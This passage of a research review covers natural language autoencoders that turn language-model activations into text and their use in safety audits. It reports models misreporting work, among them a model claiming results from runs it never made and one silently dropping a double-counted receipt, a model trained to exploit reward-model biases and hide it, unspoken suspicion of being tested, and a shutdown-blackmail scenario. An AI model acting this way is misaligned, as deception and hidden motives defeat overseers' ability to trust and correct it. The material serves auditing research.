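Even this partial success is hard to explain if "rabbit" was an arbitrary signal between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, because the edit would then have no reason to produce a mouse. But the result is evidence only about the edited words. The same explanation also quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Because both versions of the explanation contained this quotation, the subtraction would largely have cancelled its effect.

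In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The reconstruction on Opus 4.6 may have been too imprecise, or the plan may have been in another layer or spread over several tokens.

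A vector made from a text full of the word "mouse" might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers therefore tried an edit that did not name the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token of the formula, and used the difference to steer the model as before. Odd answers increased more than with a random vector. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using, but the behaviour is fragile: it changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

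### Explanations as leads

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the eventual language early and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

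The researchers began to suspect faulty training data, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This discovery doesn't depend on the reconstructor, so a private code couldn't account for it. The explanations also suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. That part remains unconfirmed, because a model trained on mismatched pairs might switch languages without representing anything about the user.

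In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception when the model gave its answer. Because no such references appeared earlier, the researchers interpret them as the model registering the discrepancy. They did not use the graph to test that interpretation.

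These cases fit the researchers' recommendation to get hypotheses from explanations and then check them by other methods. But they are selected examples, so they don't show how often such hypotheses are wrong.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and they don't always mention the suspicion. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

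To measure this more widely, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in to training. These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If such references occurred independently in 0.6% of explanations, 26% of transcripts would contain at least one.

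No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. It also fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, although several of the differences were within noise. But rewriting also changes a prompt's format, so an explanation might reflect that format rather than a belief.

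Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers added or subtracted a direction that separates prompts about testing from matched controls, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction, but not whether the direction amounts to a belief.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, and even explanations of tokens next to those mentions did not refer to testing. The researchers therefore claim only that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, not that it gives the probability the model assigns to being in a test.

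### An audit of a planted motive

The researchers also tested whether explanations help uncover a motive they knew was there. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One document described a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

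An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. To succeed, it had to find that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited reward-model errors. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped auditors connect a habit to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

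The invented documents were not in the autoencoder's own training data, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. A faint hint in an activation might have been enough for the verbalizer to name the planted motive from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer had this knowledge and think training drew it out. This may not matter to an auditor, whose goal is to learn what the model knows, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what any particular activation contained.

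The activation did seem to matter somewhat. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias, even though their weights presumably contained the same knowledge. Earlier research on this model had also found no features for the general idea in later layers.

### What the developers claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the explanations are informative and useful for auditing, and that they can reveal things a model represents but does not output. They do not claim that each statement is true, and they warn that the verbalizer could make its own inferences and describe structure that is not in the activation. They also cannot tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. Some information may be impossible to put into words, and a readable explanation would leave it out.

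They do see one advantage in using the verbalizer rather than asking the model directly. The verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor can recover the activation from its words, so it may report honestly even when the target model would lie about itself. This argument assumes that words that help the reconstructor are also honest when read in their ordinary sense, which the reward does not guarantee.

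### Use in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and continued to use it in later system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Interest in reading activations has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

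Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a process the company had already used for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Claude-based investigator reads transcripts that other monitors have flagged, together with explanations of the model's activations. It looks for places where the explanations conflict with the model's stated reasoning or go beyond its visible behaviour. Claude groups the findings and people review them. Most of the activations came from an early snapshot of Opus 5, not the released model.

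In one expense-auditing task, Opus 5 found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The explanations at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap. The omission fits that explanation, but it could also be carelessness.

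Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a coding session in which the model could not run code but still wrote that one version of a game strategy won decisively "in my runs". The explanations correctly described these results as invented and included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". It is harder to establish that the model itself represented the claim as false while writing it, since the verbalizer could have inferred that the results were invented from signs in the activation that the model was reporting test results in a conversation without tools.

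Anthropic did not regard any of the patterns in the September card as a sign of significant misalignment. The card's account of this analysis gives no rate of false explanations, and the search may pick them out disproportionately. An investigator looking for explanations that go beyond a model's visible behaviour will find both real hidden reasoning and confabulations, because invented thoughts don't match anything in the visible behaviour either.

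## Good reconstructions from mostly false explanations

To test how much a natural language autoencoder depends on the analyses Claude writes for its warm start, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false ones.

### An autoencoder trained on falsehoods

They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained a normal autoencoder for comparison. For the second autoencoder, they told Claude to work out which features a model would use to predict the next words, then write nonsense related to those features but completely false. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

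At first, a reconstructor that read the false analyses reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that read the usual analyses. But after reinforcement learning, the two complete systems scored almost the same.

Zhang and Turner then collected explanations for 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and graded them against the text, giving generous partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is true of the model's computation.

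| Analyses used at the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The normal system's claims were about eleven times as likely to be plausible as the other system's, yet its FVE was only 0.02 higher. Reinforcement learning made the normal system less truthful, cutting its plausible claims by almost two-thirds. The other system became slightly more truthful, so the reward may favor truth a little, but far too weakly to correct a system that starts out making mostly false claims.

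An explanation can be mostly false and still be about the right subject. One test passage recommended hand-resisted exercises after a set on a gym machine, and broke off partway through the word "exercise". The normal system described the passage as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing". The system with the false start described a book on exercise for rehabilitation. Both correctly reported that the text ended in "exer" but invented almost all the other details.

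### Sentences about Carthage

Training quickly removed some other unwarranted statements. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner added this sentence to each of Claude's analyses: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose the line, from the Roman senator Cato, because Qwen is very unlikely to hold this opinion. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence, but it stopped entirely within the first 100 of roughly 780 steps of reinforcement learning.

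They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the analyses themselves, to make it harder to remove. For example, Claude compared a list in one text to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 still mentioned it, without affection, and one of those referred to Carthage College.

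Explanations in these runs were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that appears in every explanation takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information about the particular activation. The metaphors varied with the text, but they used many words to convey that a list continues. The claim about Portuguese fishing villages is different, because a false statement that appears only with certain texts can help the reconstructor reproduce their activations. Training therefore offers some protection against an opinion that Claude puts into every analysis, but much less against falsehoods that depend on the text.

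### How much quoting can earn

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false explanations can score so well. First, a few true fragments may be enough. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. Earlier tests had shown that the last of an explanation's three paragraphs, which describes the final token, matters by far the most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder using only that paragraph of Claude's analyses. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps, so the other two paragraphs seem to add very little.

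Which part of the explanation matters most may depend on the activations under study. *nla thought anchors*, which examined activations from a model working towards an answer, found that the first sentence mattered most.

A more direct test leaves out the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They first built an autoencoder whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and whose reconstructor rebuilt the last activation. On average, its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the usual design. They then trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder.

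An FVE of 0.8 is much less impressive given that quoting the 12 tokens alone gives 0.64. The quotation leaves 36% of the variance unexplained and the autoencoder leaves 20%, so the autoencoder removes about 44% of the remaining error. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because this autoencoder did about as well as the usual one on most of their other tests and better at dating old books.

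Longer quotations can score even higher. In an informal follow-up posted in the discussion of Zhang and Turner's results, a reconstructor that received the exact last 64 tokens reached 0.81. The verbalizer couldn't recover those tokens from the activation, so it learned to write loose imitations of the text. For a passage of paleo recipes, it produced rambling cookbook prose that correctly ended on "macaron". These imitations reached 0.67, although the experimenter had not examined the results closely.

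Quotation works so well because the reconstructor begins as a copy of the target model. Given the original words, it can repeat much of the computation that produced the activation. Quoting the whole text could therefore earn a nearly perfect score while giving a human reader no new information. Bazzani and Mossing list verbatim repetition among the degenerate solutions to the training objective.

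Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false claims follow patterns. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal texts, the reconstructor can learn what each kind indicates. They did not measure how much this contributes. There is some evidence that the reconstructor uses a paragraph's subject. For Anthropic's released Gemma 3 12B system, *some observations about nla explanations* reports that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting it.

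### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. A language model changes one claim in an explanation, such as "forest" to "market", and leaves everything else alone. The reconstructor then reads both versions:

dependence on a claim = score with the original claim − score with the changed claim

The score measures how closely the reconstructed vector's direction matches the original's. It is 0 for the average match between unrelated activations and 1 for a perfect match. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold, so a grounded claim can still be false.

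He applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims were grounded, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The quality of the edits mattered a great deal. The first model Dingeto tried made a valid edit only 68% of the time. Most of its bad edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The model he used for the results made valid edits 99% of the time, and he filtered out the rest.

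Even so, the figure of about 2% is a lower bound. In a control where an activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction score identified that topic only 28% of the time, so the method can easily miss encoded information. Changing a claim may also have little effect if another sentence implies the same thing.

Most of the explanations' score comes from their general meaning. Paraphrasing them lowered the average score from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the nouns, verbs and other content words lowered it to 0.04. The activations seem to contain few easily readable specific facts. Dingeto used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information directly from an activation. After correcting for chance, the probes' accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed explanations will therefore often have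 to guess the details.

Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the claims showed no improvement on a separate check. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences in ways that raised the reward. Another attempt used a language model to pick the most truthful of five explanations, which reduced false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes in synthetic stories

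Dingeto's evidence for private codes comes from small models he trained on template stories with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took each activation after the third slot and before the fourth. Because the slot values were random, the activation could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later she juggled and found a bead. The explanation scored 0.94 even though it described her at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell.

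| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. The word "paint" mattered most, although painting came later in the story.

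The same kind of false wording appeared in both types of story that Dingeto tested. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

A false word that affects reconstruction could be conveying a true theme through its ordinary meaning, as the invented reference to a Korean chronicle did in Anthropic's tests, so it isn't necessarily a private code. An independent reconstructor should be able to use such a theme, but when Dingeto switched to one, grounding collapsed in the coded slots while surviving for true claims. The result was nearly the same with a reconstructor trained on different sentence patterns and a different slot order, so the code was specific to the original pair.

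These experiments don't show how common private codes are in larger systems, where explanations vary much more than a five-slot template allows. Dingeto attributes the false details in the released Qwen system mainly to information missing from the activation, and does not claim to have found a code there.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study. He adds simple classifiers that read the model's activations during training and try to predict chosen facts, such as the place in a story. The training objective becomes

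total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in its activations in a form that is easy to read. To make sure that the information is not readable only by the classifiers that trained with the model, Dingeto tests it with new probes.

With this method, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts in the synthetic stories correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. In Mia's story, the explanation now gave the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by about a third. The verbalizer still invented an ending, but the reconstruction did not depend on it. The added training increased the model's prediction error by only 0.001 nats, which raised perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) by about 0.1%.

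The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto chose 64 common words and checked whether the verbalizer could identify which of them had appeared in the recent text. It was right 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. At the same recall, a probe was right about 80% of the time, so the activation contained information missing from the verbalizer's output. Keeping 64 words readable did not clearly harm the model, but keeping 512 readable raised its perplexity by about 15% to 22%.

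The probe was also much harder to fool than the reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with a false one while trying to keep the score high. By choosing the best false word, the adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random one. With RECAP, the probe still ranked a true word above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on the ordinary model.

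RECAP protects only content chosen in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. RECAP is therefore a poor fit for finding unexpected motives, since an auditor would have to name the motive before training. Applying the method to a finished model also requires further training, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of fine-tuning without the classifiers. It shows what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. Altering the activations that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour.

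### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld give a general argument that reconstruction should not count as verification. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterize it by describing what it does. Reconstruction requires only the first kind. They compare it to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick the right person without establishing what the suspect did on the night of the crime.

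Their example uses two descriptions of Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Suppose a reconstructor recovers only the idea of Texas from each. Both would get the same score, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A real activation would contain more than Texas, so real scores would probably differ somewhat.

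The score depends only on the reconstructed vector, so the core of the argument is hard to dispute. But the argument doesn't establish how often a false explanation will score as well as a true one, because true statements could still lead to better vectors most of the time.

Denamganaï gives a reason to expect a large gap between an explanation's reconstruction score and its truth. He conjectures that reconstruction rewards explanations for distinguishing one activation from another, which is different from distinguishing true and false explanations of the same activation. Explanations of different activations usually differ in many places, so a reconstructor can easily separate them. But two explanations of the same activation may differ in only one claim, and a reconstructor that responds smoothly to small changes will return nearly the same vector for both. Dingeto's results on the released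 Qwen system fit this pattern.

The experiments also suggest that Šekrst and Geld slightly overestimate what the score shows. Zhang and Turner graded claims about the input text, which Šekrst and Geld would call identifying clauses, and found most of them false. The system could identify activations from the general subject and a few correct words, so a good score doesn't show that the specific details are correct, even in the identifying part of an explanation.

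### Do the steering experiments answer the argument?

Anthropic's steering experiments are the best evidence that characterizing words can matter. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse", or "reward" to "penalty", gave researchers a steering vector that changed the model's behavior.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the words affected the reconstruction, but argue that the model's behaviour provided the real test. They say a misleading word that led to the same vector would have received the same reconstruction score. They are right about the score, but the experiments show that the reconstructor processed these particular words in roughly their ordinary sense, so a word with a very different meaning would have been less likely to lead to the same vector.

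They also question what can be inferred about the original state from the "penalty" result. The steering vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may have reacted as if it had read in its prompt that even numbers were penalized. The same change in behaviour could occur whether the state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

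This objection also applies to the check the paper proposes. The paper suggests editing a characterizing clause and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. This takes little work and would catch clauses that have no effect. But a model might respond to a steering vector about deception even if it had not been deceiving anyone before. A more convincing test would remove whatever the clause refers to, without adding a replacement, and see whether the behaviour the clause is supposed to explain disappears.

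Šekrst and Geld also want reports to put identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields and to mark untested characterizations as hypotheses. They argue that independent evidence is usually missing for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the cases that matter most for safety. Interventions can still provide some evidence in these cases, as their proposal assumes, but researchers have no known answer to check it against.

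### Larger models and different rewards

Most of these experiments used small models. Zhang and Turner tested one model with 7 billion parameters and one-fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup, and they acknowledge that a larger system might behave differently. They also note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for entities such as people and places, and 24% for other details. However, its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either system in their main comparison.

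Lek and colleagues checked four of Anthropic's released autoencoders, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared each claim in the explanations with the source text. In a separate task, it read only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation chosen |
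|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The smallest model had the highest rate of unsupported claims, but the rate did not improve between 27 and 70 billion parameters. The models come from different families, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. An unsupported claim could also correctly describe something the model was thinking that does not appear in the text. Still, larger models alone clearly do not solve the problem. The last column shows that even mostly unsupported explanations can be very informative about what comes next.

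Lek and colleagues also found that the standard reward can miss useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and each direction is a vector of length 1. The explanation "horizontal" is correct and rules out half the options. If the reconstructor outputs the vector for "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same output has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation earns no extra reward even though it is true and useful.

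Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from a noisy version of the activation, using the explanation. If the noisy vector points up and to the right, the information that the true one is horizontal now helps. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and produced a smaller share of unsupported claims than standard training. For Gemma 3 12B, the share fell from 78% to 61%, so most claims were still unsupported. This is unsurprising because the new reward does not depend on whether the claims are true either.

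Bazzani and Mossing added such a check. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they trained for another 50 steps with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which graded claims against the text and several possible continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the normal system wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the system trained for accuracy mentioned only a "likely university setting".

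The extra reward can't correct claims about the model's own thinking, because Claude has no way to check them. Claude is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about "the model's inner state".

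## Can an outside reader tell true accounts from false ones?

A safety auditor reads an explanation to learn which of several accounts of the model is true, not to rebuild an activation. For example, the auditor may want to know whether the model worked out its answer or took it from the user. Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that explanations will help with this, and measured how much they help in two released autoencoders.

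### Relabelling every explanation

The proof applies the name swap from the toy case to a whole system. Take any verbalizer and reconstructor, and a fixed rule that exchanges texts one for one, so that two different texts never become the same text. The verbalizer produces its explanation as before, such as "Ada", and the rule turns it into "Ben". The reconstructor first applies the rule in reverse, which gives "Ada" again, and then returns the same vector as it did before the change. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and σ for the rule, the two uses of the rule cancel:

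(R after σ⁻¹) after (σ after V) = R after V

Every activation therefore leads to the same reconstruction as before, so the FVE and any other score that depends only on the activations and their reconstructions cannot change.

But an outside reader sees "Ben". If the rule replaces each true claim with a plausible false one, a reader who takes the words literally will believe the false account. If the rule is random, the explanation is no more useful than one written about something else. What a reader learns depends on whether the reader and the system give the words the same meanings, so even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is readable.

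The proof compares a system only with relabelled versions of itself, so it doesn't show how often training produces a system whose words have lost their ordinary meaning. Among the systems people train, those with better reconstruction could tend to be more readable. The warm start and the KL penalty, for instance, favour ordinary English even though the score does not. The proof also doesn't cover tests on edited explanations, such as Dingeto's, because those tests score text that the verbalizer did not write.

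Evidence is mixed on whether reconstruction and readability improve together. Anthropic's explanations did better on Anthropic's own tests as training raised their FVE. In a small experiment on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but language-model judges preferred the later explanations only 54.5% of the time, a result within noise of an even split. Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin in which the FVE rose during reinforcement learning while the explanations' success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

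### Line-ups of one true account and several false ones

To measure readability directly, Denamganaï ran 100 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection through Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. He then used each model's released autoencoder to explain one activation at the end of the assistant's reply.

Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the accounts for the test. It read each conversation and described one aspect of it in a sentence or two: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did, or what the assistant did. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one false version changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a time-travelling one.

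Several filters checked that the false versions were false. The new words could not appear in the conversation, and Qwen had to pick the true account whichever of the two it read first. Both orders were tested because Qwen tended to pick the first account. When it compared two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma had enough material left after filtering.

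A reader's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. A reader that ranks the true account above six of eight false ones scores 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Because the accounts can contain clues of their own, Denamganaï compared each score with his mismatched-evidence baseline, here using evidence from another conversation. He calls this baseline the shuffled-evidence floor and defines

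gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

One reader scored 0.615 with the right explanations and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The right explanations added 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, a gain of 12%. A gain of 0% means the right explanations were no better than the wrong ones, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

A reader can score well and still gain little over its floor. In one test, a reader scored 0.721, the best result for any reader without the transcript, but its floor was 0.699, so its gain was only 7%. The floor can also be too low, because an explanation of the wrong conversation may mislead a reader who would have done better with no explanation. The gain then overstates how much the right explanation helps.

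All the readers were models. The main one was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that read the explanation, reasoned step by step and chose one account. Denamganaï took this judge from a different model family than the writer of the accounts, in case a judge favours text from its own family. He also used the reconstructors as readers. A reconstructor turned the explanation and each account into vectors, then chose the account whose vector was closest in direction to the explanation's.

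### The right conversation, but not the right details

Denamganaï also ran an easier test in which the wrong options were accounts of other conversations. A third test used the close false accounts again but reworded the true one, so that a reader could not succeed by recognizing its original phrasing. These are the gains for Qwen:

| Reader | Evidence | Right conversation | True account | True account, reworded |
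|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language-model judge | Explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | Explanation | 64% | 18% | 7% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

Given the explanation or the activation, every reader in the table could usually identify the conversation, with gains of 58% to 74%, but could barely tell a true account of it from a close false one. The judge did better with Gemma's explanations, gaining about 25%, though still far less than the 92% to 100% it gained from transcripts.

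The reconstructors and the probe lost most of their gains on the true account when the wording changed, and what remained was indistinguishable from zero. They had apparently been recognizing the phrasing. The judge kept its gain, so it was probably using the meaning of the explanation.

A 12% gain is small in practice. The judge picked only one account from each line-up. When it picked wrongly from a line-up of nine, it still scored 0.44, because the true account tied with the seven other accounts that weren't picked. If every line-up had had nine accounts, a score of 0.615 would mean that the judge found the true account about 32% of the time, compared with 22% using the wrong explanation and 11% by guessing.

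The transcript was bound to do at least as well in principle. Denamganaï proves that, for any fact the conversation settles,

information in the explanation ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the transcript

The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about the conversation. The important result is therefore the size of the gap between transcript and explanation, which was large even for a simple reader. A small model, which only judges whether one text implies another, gained 63% from the transcript but showed no reliable gain from Qwen's explanations.

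Denamganaï argues that facts about the conversation are the easy case, and that an autoencoder that fails on them gives no evidence that it will succeed on claims nobody can check. But the experiment does not show that the verbalizer was at fault, because a single vector at the end of a reply may not retain details such as whether the story was about time travel. The linear probe, which tried to recover an overall summary of the conversation from the activation, also did poorly on details, although a probe built for one detail might find more. An explanation also fails this test whether it omits the altered detail or gets it wrong. The low gains therefore show that the explanations are a poor way to check details of the conversation, but they don't measure how often the explanations' claims are false.

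The split between the two tests fits his conjecture about what reconstruction rewards. Slava Chalnev's system had shown an earlier sign of this split. Its explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

But removing the reconstruction objective did not solve the problem. Denamganaï also tested an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, on Gemma. At the layer the autoencoder reads, the judge gained 19% from the oracle's answers, compared with 26% from the autoencoder's explanations. The comparison may be unfair to the oracle, which was given only the prompt "Describe this text." and had not been trained on that layer.

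He proposes adding a reward for explanations that help separate true accounts from false ones. Someone would have to know which accounts are true, so the reward would have the same limit as Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward.

### Reading with another family's reconstructor

In Dingeto's synthetic stories, private codes stopped working when he changed the reconstructor. If such codes caused the failure on the line-ups, an autoencoder's own reconstructor should recover more information from its explanations than an outside reconstructor does.

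On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did at least as well as Qwen's own. It gained 0.3 percentage points more on the original accounts and 5.3 points more on the reworded ones, though neither difference is distinguishable from zero. It was also 15 points better at identifying the conversation from a reworded account.

On Gemma's original accounts, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's. On the reworded accounts, it gained 18 points less because it fell below its own floor. Denamganaï has not explained this fall. He concludes that private conventions can make explanations harder for outsiders to read, as they seem to for Gemma, but do not explain why both systems fail to distinguish true accounts from false ones.

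The swap can't fully separate private codes from reading ability, because Gemma's reconstructor comes from a larger model and may be better at reading any explanation. If it is better by about 6 points on all explanations, the results on the original accounts would fit an advantage of about 6 points for each reconstructor, including Qwen's, on its own partner's text.

The method can also miss a private code, because the same reconstructor reads both the explanation and the accounts. Suppose a pair uses "Ben" to mean Ada. Its own reconstructor would turn the explanation "Ben" and the false account "Ben" into the same vector, so it would choose the false account just as an outsider would.

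Testing whether another model's reconstructor can rebuild the activation avoids this problem. An outside reconstructor that decoded "Ben" by its literal meaning would return the wrong vector. Anurin ran such a test on released autoencoders, and Denamganaï reports that switching to another model's reconstructor reduced reconstruction quality by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If that training had raised the FVE from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the outside reconstructor would reach between 0.52 and 0.64. A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can therefore use much of the text. The loss could come from a private code or from differences between the models. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt.

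Denamganaï also had an outside model reword 60 of Qwen's explanations while keeping their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction 2% of the way towards the reconstruction from an unrelated conversation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it 15%. But about one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25%, and he couldn't tell which ones by reading them. Like Anthropic's paraphrases, this test can't rule out a code that replaces one claim with another.

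The judge provides better evidence on this point because it came from another company and took the words at face value, but still gained 73% when identifying conversations. The words that convey the general subject must therefore have roughly their ordinary meaning. The details are more likely to be missing than encoded, since Dingeto also found few readable specific facts in Qwen's activations.

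### Whether a hint changed the answer

An auditor who has the transcript can already tell what the conversation was about, so an explanation could add more on a question that the transcript leaves open, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer.

Denamganaï had both models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. In one example, Qwen chose B when the prompt had no hint. When the prompt mentioned a professor who favoured D, Qwen switched to D, so the hint changed the answer. When the professor favoured B, Qwen still chose B. With either hint, an auditor would see only the hint and an answer that agrees with it. The run without a hint, which no reader saw, established which account was true. Other prompts hid the hint in answer metadata or grading code, or presented it as the result of unauthorized access.

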